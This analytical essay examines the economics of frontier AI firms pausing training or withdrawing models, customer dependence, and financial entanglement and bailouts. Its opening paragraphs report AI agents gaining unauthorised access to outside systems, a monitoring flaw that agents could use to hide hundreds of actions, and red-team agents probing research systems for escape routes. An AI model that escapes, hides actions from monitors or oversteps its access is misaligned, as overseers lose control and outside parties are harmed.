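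OpenAI ended this pause after 11 days. It set teams of AI agents to look for ways out of its research systems, fixed the flaws they found and restarted training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Outsiders cannot easily judge whether 11 days was long enough. Earlier in the year, two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

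Anthropic's pause was narrower. Its August 2026 post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, said the company had paused its higher-risk training environments (simulated settings in which models practise tasks) for several weeks. Its models had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests, after they were accidentally given internet access. But according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic maintained that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own report.

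Pausing can also protect the company itself. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. Several senior safety staff had already gone, including the head of safety systems. OpenAI also had to tell more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and another serious break-in could have brought lawsuits or new regulation. These risks made a short pause easier for OpenAI's managers to choose.

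### The return of GPT-4o

OpenAI had more trouble withdrawing a model that people were already using. When it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, including some who had grown attached to GPT-4o's warmer manner, and within days OpenAI brought it back for paying subscribers. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, when by its own account only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day.

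These users could switch to GPT-5 at no extra charge, and OpenAI considered it the better model. Subscribers who feel attached to one model may still cancel, even if its successor does the same work better. A company that predicted losses from test scores alone would expect nearly all the revenue to move to the new model, and would underestimate how much it would lose by withdrawing the old one.

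The protest delayed the withdrawal by about six months but did not prevent it. OpenAI was replacing an old product rather than responding to an emergency, so it could give in and wait until most users had stopped using the model. A company that found an urgent danger in a popular model would have to act while users were still attached to it. The reversal shows that angry users can quickly change a company's decision when the reason for withdrawal is weak, but it doesn't show that OpenAI would have backed down if the model had been dangerous.

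### Stopping alone and stopping together

Competition makes it harder for a company to suspend its best model voluntarily, because many of its customers move to rivals. If all the leading companies suspend comparable models, customers mostly make do with older ones. In the earlier example, a one-month suspension costs $0.68 billion if the company keeps a quarter of the model's margin. If a joint halt let it keep three quarters, the cost would fall to $0.23 billion.

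Suppose two companies, A and B, each sell a risky model. A company that pauses alone loses 6 as customers leave, and its rival gains 5. If both pause, each loses only 2. Each pause also makes an industry-wide scandal less likely, which is worth 2 to each company. The table shows each company's overall result, using these invented numbers.

| | B pauses | B carries on |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | A +2, B +2 | A −4, B +7 |
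| A carries on | A +7, B −4 | A 0, B 0 |

Whatever B does, A does better by carrying on than by pausing. If B pauses, A gets 7 instead of 2, and if B carries on, A gets 0 instead of losing 4. The same is true for B, so in this prisoner's dilemma both carry on, although both would do better if they paused together.

OpenAI's decision to pause its own training in August does not fit this pattern, probably because much of the danger was to OpenAI itself. A would pause whatever B did if pausing also spared A a loss of more than 5 that only A would bear, such as another break-in by its own models. Companies are therefore more likely to stop alone when their own systems are misbehaving than when customers might misuse a model, because most of the harm from misuse falls on other people.

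Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it requires as its models become more powerful, used to commit the company to pausing training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control them, even if its competitors did not pause. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

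Anthropic's reason was that the world becomes less safe if one developer stops while its rivals race ahead, as The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* summarises it. A careful company that stops loses customers and falls behind, leaving it with less money and weaker models for studying safety, while less careful companies build the same dangerous capability. On this view, a lone pause prevents too little harm to be worthwhile, regardless of what the company loses.

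Any frontier company can use this reasoning. If each one waits for the others, nobody stops, and every company can blame its rivals. Each company also judges for itself how far ahead it is and how reckless the others are, and it has a financial interest in the answer.

Anthropic's argument also applies better to some dangers than to others. If criminals want a model that can write hacking tools, withdrawing one product may only send them to another. But if a company's own models are breaking out of its test systems, stopping the tests prevents those incidents regardless of what rivals do. The argument gives little reason to continue in that case, and Anthropic did pause its riskier training environments.

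OpenAI's experience suggests that a short pause need not ruin a company's competitive position. Bloomberg reported that when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, it said the model outperformed Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of multistep professional work at a fraction of the cost, though this was OpenAI's own comparison on one benchmark. Anthropic could fairly reply that its old pledge had no time limit, and that a year-long pause would be far more damaging than an 11-day one.

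Anthropic's S-1 suggests that a long pause would be especially damaging to the company. Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. Stopping training would therefore delay every later model as well as the next one. Mowshowitz also thinks the filing plays down both the danger of AI and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, because the company wants to sound as normal as possible to investors. If so, the filing may understate what Anthropic would give up for safety, but investors who relied on it would have grounds to complain if the company later gave up more.

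According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic will take only one pacing measure without its rivals, which is to accept embedded evaluators, outside experts who check its work from inside the company. Evaluators cost much less than a halt, so this promise is weak evidence of whether Anthropic would accept a large loss. But they could make a joint slowdown easier to arrange, because companies are more likely to hold back if independent evaluators can confirm that their rivals are doing the same.

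Frontier companies had signed a joint letter on "pacing" by August, but Axios noted that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that pacing means giving a company enough time, voluntarily or not, to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than imposing a fixed delay. Her definition would let companies stop for different lengths of time, but without a shared standard, each could decide it had taken long enough.

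### Models that already earn money

OpenAI and Anthropic kept selling their main products during their safety pauses, so these decisions are a poor guide to what would happen if the dangerous model brought in most of the revenue.

When a company holds back a new model, no customer has built anything on it yet, and the company loses no existing sales. It gives up possible growth, which investors may forgive more easily than a fall in revenue. OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion in November 2026, after two training pauses and a scrapped release. It had also postponed its stock-market listing until the following year, so it had no public share price to fall.

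The known cases probably also make companies look more willing to stop than they are. A company that holds back a model for safety has good reason to announce it, because doing so makes it look responsible. If safety staff recommended a delay and managers released the model anyway, outsiders might never find out. Without a count of such cases, nobody can calculate how often companies put safety ahead of a launch.

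A harder test of a company's willingness to withdraw a model would be a serious fault in its best-selling one, with no repaired version ready and rivals eager to take its customers. Anthropic withdrew a flagship model from paying customers in June 2026, but only because the government ordered it to.

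## How far users and businesses depend on one AI company

When a company takes a model offline, its customers bear part of the cost. They may also complain to politicians, who then have a selfish reason to hesitate. How much users depend on a frontier company therefore affects both *S*, the cost to society of stopping, and *D*, the cost to whoever makes the decision.

A customer depends on a service if losing it would do serious damage before a substitute is running. Someone who asks Claude for a recipe every evening uses it often but hardly depends on it, because ChatGPT is a minute away. A bank that uses Claude once a month to look for fraud could depend on it heavily if no other system can read its records. A customer's loss from an interruption of *T* days is roughly

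loss = *v* × (*d* + *g* × (*T* − *d*)) + *C*

where *v* is what the service is worth per day, *d* is the number of days until a substitute works, *g* is the share of the value that the substitute fails to restore, and *C* is the bill for setting it up. Together, *d*, *g* and *C* determine the switching cost, which is what a customer loses in money, time and quality by moving to another supplier. A customer who expects the service back soon can simply wait, and then loses *v* × *T*.

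### Dependence on AI, on one company and on one model

If one model goes offline, customers can use the company's other models. If the whole company stops, they have to switch to a rival, and if every supplier stops, they have to do the work by hand or leave it undone. A customer who would lose a great deal without AI may therefore lose very little when one supplier stops.

Many software developers feel dependent on AI in general. In August 2025 METR began an experiment to measure how AI tools affect developers' speed. METR (2026) reported that significantly more developers were declining to take part because they did not want to work without AI. They would presumably feel the same whichever company supplied their tools. Their reluctance is also a poor measure of how much output they would lose without AI, because METR's earlier study, which used data from February to June 2025, found that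 AI tools made experienced open-source developers 20% slower.

A business that needs AI depends on Anthropic in particular only if it can't quickly switch to a close substitute from a rival, which is often the case. It may have spent months connecting a model to its software and getting lawyers and security staff to approve it. Its engineers may have adjusted their prompts, the written instructions that steer a model, to suit one model's habits. Differences between models matter more for agents, which are models that carry out long tasks using software tools, because a small change in behaviour at one step can spoil every later step. The supplier may also hold past conversations or a specially trained version of the model that the customer needs.

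Substitutes can also fail together. On 13 January 2026, a configuration error disrupted GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, for 46 minutes. GitHub (2026) reported that recovery took another 35 minutes because OpenAI, which supplied models to Copilot, was also having problems. A business that kept ChatGPT as its backup for Copilot would have relied on OpenAI for both. If a legal order covered every frontier developer, a backup from a different developer would not help either.

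Whether another model is a close substitute depends on the task. Schneier and Sanders consider the best models largely interchangeable, but government tests found that Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, was far behind the strongest closed models on one hard task. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes the British and American tests, in which models attacked a simulated corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to get through. Kimi K3 succeeded once in ten attempts, and the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so they were comparing raw ability rather than the products on sale. The gap is probably much smaller for easier tasks, such as drafting an email.

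### What adoption figures measure

By June 2026, more than 1,000 companies were each paying Anthropic over $1 million a year, about twice as many as two months earlier, according to PitchBook. Eight of the ten largest US companies by revenue were running Claude in live systems. PitchBook also credits Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, with 54% of "enterprise coding", which could mean a share of spending, users or code. OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users, according to ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows*.

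These figures indicate how many customers would notice an interruption, but not how much each would lose. A company that pays $1 million a year presumably thinks it gets at least that much value, or about $2,700 a day. If a rival's model would do the same work for the same price, the company would lose only the cost of switching. If it has built its main product around Claude, it could lose many times what it pays.

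If an AI company with a large market share shut down, many customers would be looking for a substitute on the same day.

### Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT

Researchers have had one good chance to observe what happens when a whole country loses an AI service. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT for users in Italy on 31 March 2023, after the country's data protection authority objected to how the company handled personal data, and restored access on 28 April. Because the ban came without warning and applied in only one country, economists could compare changes in Italy with changes elsewhere over the same period.

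Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, studied Italy's ChatGPT ban by following more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, in Italy, Austria and France. Among users who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of publishing a new software release fell by about half in Italy over the first two business days of the ban, then recovered. But only about 2.4% of these users published a release on a typical day, and broader measures of their output showed no significant change.

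*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), a later version of the study, replaced this result. It used data on more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison group and covered four working days on either side of the ban. It found no significant overall effect on output, except that Italian users closed fewer issues (reports of bugs or requests for changes). Less experienced users were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two business days of the ban, after which the effect shrank. A possible explanation is that beginners had been losing more time to ChatGPT's mistakes than they saved with its help.

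In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about beginners. They followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks, including the four weeks of the ban. They measured output by counting new projects, code changes and proposals to merge code. Output in Italy fell by 6.4% during the ban and returned to its earlier level afterwards. Among the newest quarter of users, it fell by 15.2% and had not fully recovered four weeks after access returned. More experienced users showed no significant change.

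The studies may disagree partly because they cover different time spans. Kreitmeir and Raschky mainly checked whether a user had done anything on a given day in the first week, while Bonabi and colleagues counted contributions over a month. The longer study is a better guide to a suspension lasting weeks, but its weekly estimates are uneven, with output about 8% lower in the first week, almost normal by the third and about 7% lower in the fourth. Its average also includes developers who never used ChatGPT. If only a third had used it, a 6.4% average fall would mean that users' output fell by about 19%.

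Some Italians got around the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky found a sudden jump in searches for virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be in another country, and in the use of Tor, which hides a user's location. Many employers forbid these tools on work computers, so these workarounds probably helped individuals more than large companies. Because some people kept their access, the studies may understate the effects of losing it completely.

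Italy's ban on ChatGPT also seems to have affected financial analysts' work. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) studied 177 analysts who covered 112 Italian firms, about a third of them working in Italy. During the ban, analysts in Italy became 10.9% less likely to issue a forecast, relative to analysts abroad who covered the same firm. This comparison is persuasive because any news about the firm would have reached both groups. The peer-reviewed version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), adds that forecasts became less accurate and that the effects were stronger among analysts whose earlier reports looked more like AI-assisted writing.

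Their share-price result is harder to interpret. The 2023 version compared 228 Italian firms with 228 similar European ones and found that Italian firms in the industries most exposed to AI lost about 9% of their value relative to their counterparts during the ban, with no notable recovery in the next two months. A month's profit is usually less than 1% of a company's market value, so losing ChatGPT for four weeks could not justify such a fall. Investors may have feared stricter rules in future, as Bertomeu and colleagues suggest, or something else may have hurt those firms. The Italian stock market as a whole showed no significant reaction.

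All these studies are also limited as evidence of dependence on one company, because Italians had few legal alternatives to ChatGPT in 2023. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that Claude and Google's Bard remained accessible during the ban. Bonabi and colleagues give later European launch dates, July 2023 for Bard and May 2024 for Claude, and Bertomeu and colleagues agree on the date for Bard. If the later dates are right, the ban took away almost every general-purpose chatbot, and the studies measured something closer to dependence on AI in general.

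GitHub Copilot was still available in Italy, but Bonabi and colleagues found no evidence that many developers switched to it. Output fell by 5.2% in projects written in programming languages that Copilot fully supported and by 8.5% in projects written in other languages. Switching to Copilot could explain the smaller fall, but the difference is too small to distinguish from chance. Copilot cost money and Italians had good reason to expect ChatGPT back soon, which may have discouraged switching.

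### Why agents may make an interruption worse

In 2023 a programmer typically asked ChatGPT a question and copied the answer. By 2026 agents were writing and testing whole programs with little supervision. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers and estimated that autocomplete tools raised the number of code changes by 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the total gain to 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%. But the number of software releases rose by only 30%.

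If developers lost all AI coding tools and immediately returned to their old pace, their code changes would drop by about 64%, from 2.8 times the original level back to that level. Releases would drop by about 23%. Both figures are well above the 6.4% in Italy, though the Italian average includes people who did not use AI. A developer who lost only Claude could still use a rival's agent and would lose much less.

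Agents also make a shutdown more disruptive from the first day. An employee who loses a chatbot works more slowly, but an automated process that calls a model thousands of times an hour stops unless someone has programmed an alternative. A virtual private network would not restore access if the company had switched off the model everywhere, as Anthropic did in June 2026. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Anthropic's customers had no warning and no contractual remedy.

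### Evidence from outages

Technical failures interrupt AI services every few weeks, which lets researchers measure how much users depend on them. *Does generative AI facilitate investor trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) examined eight major ChatGPT outages between February and August 2023. Trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange was about 6% below average during the outages, according to Singapore Management University, where two of the three researchers work. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) compared five-minute intervals and found that individual investors traded 5.6% less while ChatGPT was down.

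The two results are very similar, and they suggest that many investors had no backup open or did not use one. They are limited evidence of harm, because an investor who postpones a trade for an hour may lose nothing, and some will be better off not trading.

Claude's customers have often had to cope with failures. ICTbusiness counts 314,996 user reports of problems with Claude in the first quarter of 2026 on Downdetector, a site that tracks outages, with nearly three times as many in March as in February. *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services* found that Claude failed more often than ChatGPT but recovered faster. After an outage on 24 February, a start-up founder claimed, without any measurement, that there had been a "90% productivity drop" in Silicon Valley, according to NDTV's *Brief Claude AI Outage Led To "90% Productivity Drop In Silicon Valley"*.

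Customers did not desert Anthropic over these outages. Its annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion in April 2026, according to PitchBook. Customers may have been locked in, but they may also have found that an hour's interruption did them little harm, or that Claude was worth the trouble. Short outages are weak evidence of how much harm a suspension of several weeks would do.

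### Switching, and using several suppliers

Large businesses can run more than one AI tool. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) examines Microsoft's early 2026 rollout of both Claude Code and the command-line version of its own GitHub Copilot. Developers who already know both tools can switch more easily than those who have to learn a new one during an outage. But a company with two tools still has to check which models each one uses and whether either could take over the other's work at short notice.

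Buying the same model through two clouds offers less protection than buying models from two companies. If Amazon's data centres fail, a customer may still be able to reach Claude through Google, but an order to shut down Claude would end access through both.

PitchBook claims that switching costs outlast a benchmark lead because customers have built Claude deeply into their software pipelines and regulatory compliance procedures. It estimates that existing customers spend about 40% more each year, after counting those who leave. The argument is reasonable, but the evidence is thin. When PitchBook published its note in June 2026, Claude led GPT-5.5 by 69.2% to 58.6% on SWE-bench Pro, a test of programming ability. Customers had little reason to leave the better product, so their loyalty is almost no evidence of switching costs. PitchBook acknowledges that its score for the strength of Anthropic's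 position assumes that customers will stay even without the lead.

A fairer test would follow the same customers after a rival had overtaken Claude. Anthropic's weak third quarter was a rough version of this test. If Mowshowitz is right that unpopular models and a strong rival partly caused it, customers can move at least their new work within a few months. Total revenue still rose, which fits PitchBook's view that customers keep existing systems where they are. Customers probably move new projects easily and old ones slowly, but measuring the two separately would require customer-level data that Anthropic has not published.

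Metered pricing makes Anthropic easier to leave than many business software suppliers. Customers who pay by use can move one task at a time and keep Claude for the work it does best.

### A firm with a backup and a firm without one

Suppose two firms use agents from the same supplier for work worth $100,000 per working day. One has prepared for a switch by signing a contract with a second supplier and regularly testing its agents on that supplier's model. It can switch in half a day for $20,000, and the substitute is 10% worse. The other firm hasn't prepared, so it needs ten working days to sign a contract, pass a security review and rewrite its prompts. This costs $300,000, and because the switch is rushed, the substitute is 20% worse.

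The table applies the formula above to invented numbers. It assumes that each firm knows how long the interruption will last and chooses the cheaper of switching and waiting.

| Interruption | Prepared firm's loss | Unprepared firm's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Two hours | $25,000 (waits) | $25,000 (waits) |
| One working day | $75,000 (switches) | $100,000 (waits) |
| 20 working days | $265,000 (switches) | $1,500,000 (switches) |
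| 60 working days | $665,000 (switches) | $2,300,000 (switches) |

The backup doesn't help in a two-hour outage, but it saves more than $1.2 million in a 20-day suspension. The unprepared firm should start switching only if it expects the interruption to last at least about 14 working days. It won't know how long the interruption will last, so it may wait a week for a service that stays offline for two months.

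Keeping a second supplier ready also costs money. At $150,000 a year, it pays for itself only if the chance of a 20-day suspension is above about 12% a year. A firm that puts the risk at 5% would be right not to spend the money, but if thousands of firms make the same choice, a suspension would do far more harm to society. These firms would depend on one supplier because of a reasonable judgment about risk, even though they had alternatives.

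Advance notice reduces the loss. If the unprepared firm had ten working days' warning, it could set up the substitute while the original still worked, and a 20-day suspension would cost it $700,000 instead of $1.5 million. A government withdrawing a model over a slow-moving danger can therefore spare firms much of the loss by announcing the order early, but in an emergency the model would continue to do harm during the notice period.

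### Whether rivals have room for the customers

A tested backup is of little use if the second supplier has no spare chips. Woodward and Rogoyski describe material shortages of AI chips and memory, and Anthropic says in its filing that demand has exceeded its capacity. If rivals are equally short of capacity, a sudden influx of customers would bring slow responses, usage limits and higher prices.

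Suppose a company serving 30% of the market stops operating, and its rivals can immediately increase their service by 5%. They could absorb only 3.5 of the 30 percentage points, or about 12% of the displaced work. Customers with existing contracts would probably get most of that capacity, and everyone else would have to wait or use smaller models that need fewer chips.

Rivals could find more capacity by taking chips away from research. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic used about 2.5 times as much compute for research and internal use as for paying customers. If rivals divide their compute the same way, they could serve all the remaining customers by diverting about 15% of what they use for research. They would have a strong incentive to do so because serving customers has a high margin. But chips set up for training may not suit customer requests, and moving them would take time. Frontier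 companies do not generally publish their spare capacity, so outsiders cannot tell whether the switch would take days or months.

The chips that a closed or suspended company had been using would also still exist. PitchBook reports that Anthropic rents more than 220,000 chips from SpaceX, which owns the competing developer xAI, for $1.25 billion a month, and that either side can end the contract with 90 days' notice. If Anthropic closed for good, SpaceX could use those chips to serve Anthropic's former customers or rent them to another developer. During a short suspension, Anthropic would presumably keep paying for the chips so that it could resume service, and rivals could not use them. Customers could therefore face a worse shortage in the first weeks of a suspension than they would a year after a permanent shutdown.

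If the shutdown order covers only one model, the shortage is much milder, because the company can use the freed chips to run its other models for the same customers. Those customers would then lose the difference in quality between the two models and have to adjust their prompts.

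## Financial entanglement and the case for a government rescue

If a frontier AI company closed, its suppliers and lenders would lose money along with its customers. Suppliers have bought chips and built data centres because the company promised to pay for them, and banks have lent money because of those promises. If the losses threatened the wider economy, a government might feel it had to rescue the company. This fear comes from banking, so it helps to start with why a bank's failure is dangerous.

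### How a bank becomes too big to fail

A bank takes deposits that customers can withdraw at any time and lends the money out for years, so even a sound bank cannot repay all its depositors at once. If enough of them fear that it will run out of cash, each has good reason to withdraw before the others do. This rush, called a run, can cause a bank to fail within days. The bank has to sell its assets for whatever it can get, which pushes down prices and causes losses at other banks that hold similar assets.

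A run on a large bank does more damage because it leaves more debts unpaid. If the bank has borrowed from other banks, its failure weakens them too. If it handles payments that no competitor can take over quickly, healthy businesses may not be able to pay their staff. In 2008, governments had only days to decide whether to rescue banks, and several judged that a rescue would cost less than a collapse.

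Anthropic has no depositors and enough cash to make anything like a bank run unlikely. Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026) reports that it held $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and that $69.8 billion of its contracts and leases would fall due over the next 12 months. In the third quarter, its costs other than compute ran at an annual rate of about $31 billion. A year without any sales would therefore use up about $101 billion, and probably less, since Anthropic would stop paying resellers' fees. On these figures, a government could suspend Anthropic's whole service for a year without bankrupting it, unless suppliers or lenders treated the suspension as grounds to cancel contracts or demand early payment.

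A company that has to keep raising money, as OpenAI did in 2025, is more exposed, because investors who refuse to fund the next round can harm it much as depositors harm a bank by withdrawing their money, though usually over months.

Anthropic listed at a valuation of roughly $1.5 trillion, which measures what its shareholders could lose, and they cannot demand their money back. A bank's failure is dangerous because of what the bank owes to others, and the closest equivalent for Anthropic is what it has promised its suppliers.

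AI companies most resemble banks in their financial ties to other companies. Amazon has invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023 and agreed to provide up to $15 billion more in financing as computing capacity comes online, according to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*. In return, Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, and must pay the difference if it spends less. Amazon has also built a data-centre campus, Rainier, specifically for Anthropic's models. If Anthropic failed, Amazon would lose a customer, an investment and possibly a loan at once.

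The lack of substitutes is a problem for some users, including banks. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), an analysis of British financial regulation, argues that a firm can own an AI system that is safe, fair and well documented, yet be unable to replace it in a service the firm must keep running. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee has identified the concentration of AI providers as a concern for the financial system as a whole. Suppliers face a similar problem, because the owner of a data centre built for Anthropic would have to find another tenant if the company shut down.

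### How much Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to pay

Anthropic's compute commitments are its contracts to pay for chips or data-centre capacity over future years. Reported totals range from about $500 billion to $900 billion, mainly because they come from different dates and include different things.

The lowest figure comes from a confidential draft of Anthropic's S-1. In September 2026, Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* reported planned spending of at least $518 billion with six suppliers: $161.2 billion for leases on equipment from the chipmaker Broadcom, $111.1 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon, up to $84.5 billion for xAI, $31.4 billion for Microsoft and more than $20 billion for the chipmaker AMD. The Broadcom, Google, Amazon and Microsoft contracts make up about 80% of the total, the same share that Anthropic said it could not cancel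 or had to pay regardless of use.

Anthropic blacked out the total of its computing commitments in the public S-1 on 26 October, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026), so outsiders calculated their own. UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity*, citing Fortune, gave $542 billion to $567 billion, made up of $417 billion in signed agreements and $125 billion to $150 billion in capacity reserved for 2028 to 2031. Tom's Hardware calculated roughly $800 billion and MarketWatch $807 billion. IBTimes UK cautions that MarketWatch's sum combined firm commitments with spending that might never happen.

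A week later, Anthropic published its own total of $895.4 billion in purchases and leases. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that it raised this to $900.9 billion on 10 November. Infobae reports that about $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion is subject to termination rights or to conditions such as financing and regulatory approval. That leaves about $682 billion in firmer commitments. The total excludes the $125 billion to $150 billion of reserved Google chip capacity, which would take it above $1 trillion.

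About half of the $895.4 billion falls due by the end of 2030, and most of the rest between 2031 and 2045. After the first 12 months, the payments average about $116 billion a year until the end of 2030. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year, so it needs to grow by about 70% to cover these payments alone. This is achievable, since revenue rose by 47% in the third quarter, but growth had slowed from 144% in the second.

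OpenAI's spending commitments are larger and less well documented. In late 2025, the investor Brad Gerstner asked Altman about $1.4 trillion in commitments against $13 billion in revenue, according to an opinion column in The Blaze. OpenAI has not published an S-1, so outsiders cannot check how much of that spending it could cancel. Its compute commitments for 2026 were estimated at about $50 billion, under 4% of the total, so nearly all the spending was due after 2026.

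If Anthropic stopped paying, its suppliers would lose much less than $900 billion, because they could cancel data centres they had not started and rent out the finished ones. Suppose Anthropic had promised $10 billion a year for capacity that costs $3 billion a year to run. The supplier would lose $4 billion a year if it found a new tenant at $6 billion, or $7 billion a year if it found nobody and switched the machines off. The loss depends on whether other companies still want the chips. They probably would if only Anthropic had failed, but might not if demand for AI had collapsed.

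### Who would bear the losses

One of Anthropic's chip deals shows how losses could spread. Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and the investment firm Blackstone are financing a new company that will buy $63 billion of Broadcom chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic from 2027, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*, which cites Fortune. If Anthropic stops paying, the equipment goes up for sale. If it sells for less than 72.5% of the amount outstanding, Broadcom covers the difference.

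The table assumes that $60 billion is outstanding when Anthropic stops paying, so Broadcom's guarantee covers the first $43.5 billion. The sale prices are invented, and the last column treats the new company's financiers as a single group.

| Equipment sells for | Broadcom pays | Financiers lose |
|---|---|---|
| $50bn | nothing | $10bn |
| $30bn | $13.5bn | $16.5bn |
| $10bn | $33.5bn | $16.5bn |

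The financiers can lose at most 27.5% of what they are owed, as long as Broadcom can pay. Broadcom covers any further losses, and it would probably have to pay when weak demand for chips was already hurting its own business. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a professor at Columbia Business School, told Fortune that supplier guarantees may reduce the risk to individual lenders while concentrating it in the wider financial system. Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA added that Google's specialised chips, which Broadcom produces, are riskier to re-lease than Nvidia's because fewer customers can use them.

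Broadcom is also exposed to Anthropic through convertible notes. Anthropic can issue it up to $42 billion of these notes to cover lease payments, at 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic misses agreed revenue conditions. If Anthropic's sales fall short, Broadcom could be lending it the money to pay leases that Broadcom itself has guaranteed. This gives Broadcom a strong reason to keep Anthropic in business with private money before any government has to consider a rescue.

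Smaller suppliers have less room to help. Google, Amazon and Microsoft have large businesses that don't depend on Anthropic, but Anthropic's contracts also include $44.6 billion for Nscale and $41.3 billion for Lambda, two infrastructure companies. Observer's *Dario Amodei’s $518 Billion Bet Gives AI’s Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026) points out that suppliers have to build or buy capacity before they can earn anything from it. If a small supplier borrows to do so, a default by one large customer could cause the supplier to default too.

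These debts are hard to add up. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, notes that technology companies finance many data centres through special-purpose vehicles, separate legal entities whose borrowing does not appear on the parent company's balance sheet. The institute warns in *Protect the Public from AI Data Center-Fueled Economic Collapse* that a downturn could spread from a few large buyers to pension funds and life insurance policies. Some funds already have a lot at stake; Cape Fear Advisors found one with $134 million in Anthropic, about 18% of its assets.

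Falling share prices would probably spread losses to more households than debt would. Matthew Scherer's Open Markets Institute report *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires* calculates that eight US technology companies were worth $22 trillion in March 2026. They made up 36% of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, compared with 15% for the top eight at the peak of the dot-com bubble. About 60% of Americans own shares.

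Anthropic's listing value equals about 2.5% of the index, so its shareholders could lose everything without much direct effect on national wealth. The greater danger is that its failure would persuade investors that they had overestimated demand for AI. If the eight companies' shares fell by 20%, shareholders would lose $4.4 trillion. If those shareholders were all American households and cut their spending by three cents for every dollar lost, spending would fall by $132 billion, or about 0.4% of US gross domestic product (GDP). That would hurt the economy but would not necessarily cause a recession. The estimate overstates the fall in American household spending because foreign investors own some of the shares, but it also leaves out the cuts in investment that would probably follow.

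According to the Revolving Door Project, a group that campaigns against bailouts, the ratings agency Fitch named two major short-term risks to financial markets in its outlook for the third quarter of 2026: a correction in AI markets and the fallout from the war with Iran.

### How much growth depends on AI investment

In late 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, wrote that AI-related investment accounted for half of US GDP growth and that a reversal would risk a recession. The share of growth attributed to AI depends on how one treats imported equipment. GDP measures what a country produces, so when a US company buys a server from abroad, statisticians count the purchase as investment and then subtract it as an import.

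Suppose US GDP grows by $600 billion in a year when AI investment rises by $300 billion, and $180 billion of that increase is spent on imported equipment. The increase adds only $120 billion to US production, or 20% of GDP growth, rather than the 50% suggested by counting the imports. If AI investment then fell back by the same amount, US production would directly lose $120 billion and foreign factories would lose $180 billion in sales.

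AI investment also adds to growth only while it is rising. If companies spent the same amount two years in a row, their spending would add nothing to growth in the second year. So growth will lose this support at some point even if no company fails.

A single company matters much less than these national figures suggest. The $70.7 billion that Anthropic owes suppliers in the year to September 2027 is about 0.2% of US GDP, and part of it will presumably pay for imports. Losing all that spending would not by itself cause a recession. An industry-wide halt would be far more serious, and Leicht finds it hard to see how OpenAI could fail without bringing down the rest of the industry, because so many other companies have deals with it and investors' confidence would collapse. If so, officials deciding whether to let OpenAI or Anthropic fail could not rely on the company's small share of GDP.

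### Why governments struggle to rule out a rescue

A government does best to announce that it will never rescue a company, because managers and lenders will then take more care. But if a company gets into trouble anyway, and its collapse would cost the economy 100 while a rescue would cost 40, the government saves 60 by breaking its word. Lenders can work this out in advance, so they may never believe the promise.

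Companies that expect a rescue have reason to take more risk. Suppose a company can expand slowly for a guaranteed gain of 10, or borrow heavily for an even chance of gaining 40 or losing 50. Borrowing loses 5 on average, so a company that bears its own losses would expand slowly. But if the company expects the state to cover 70% of any loss, it would lose only 15 if the gamble failed and would gain 12.5 on average, so it would borrow. Taxpayers would then lose 17.5 on average.

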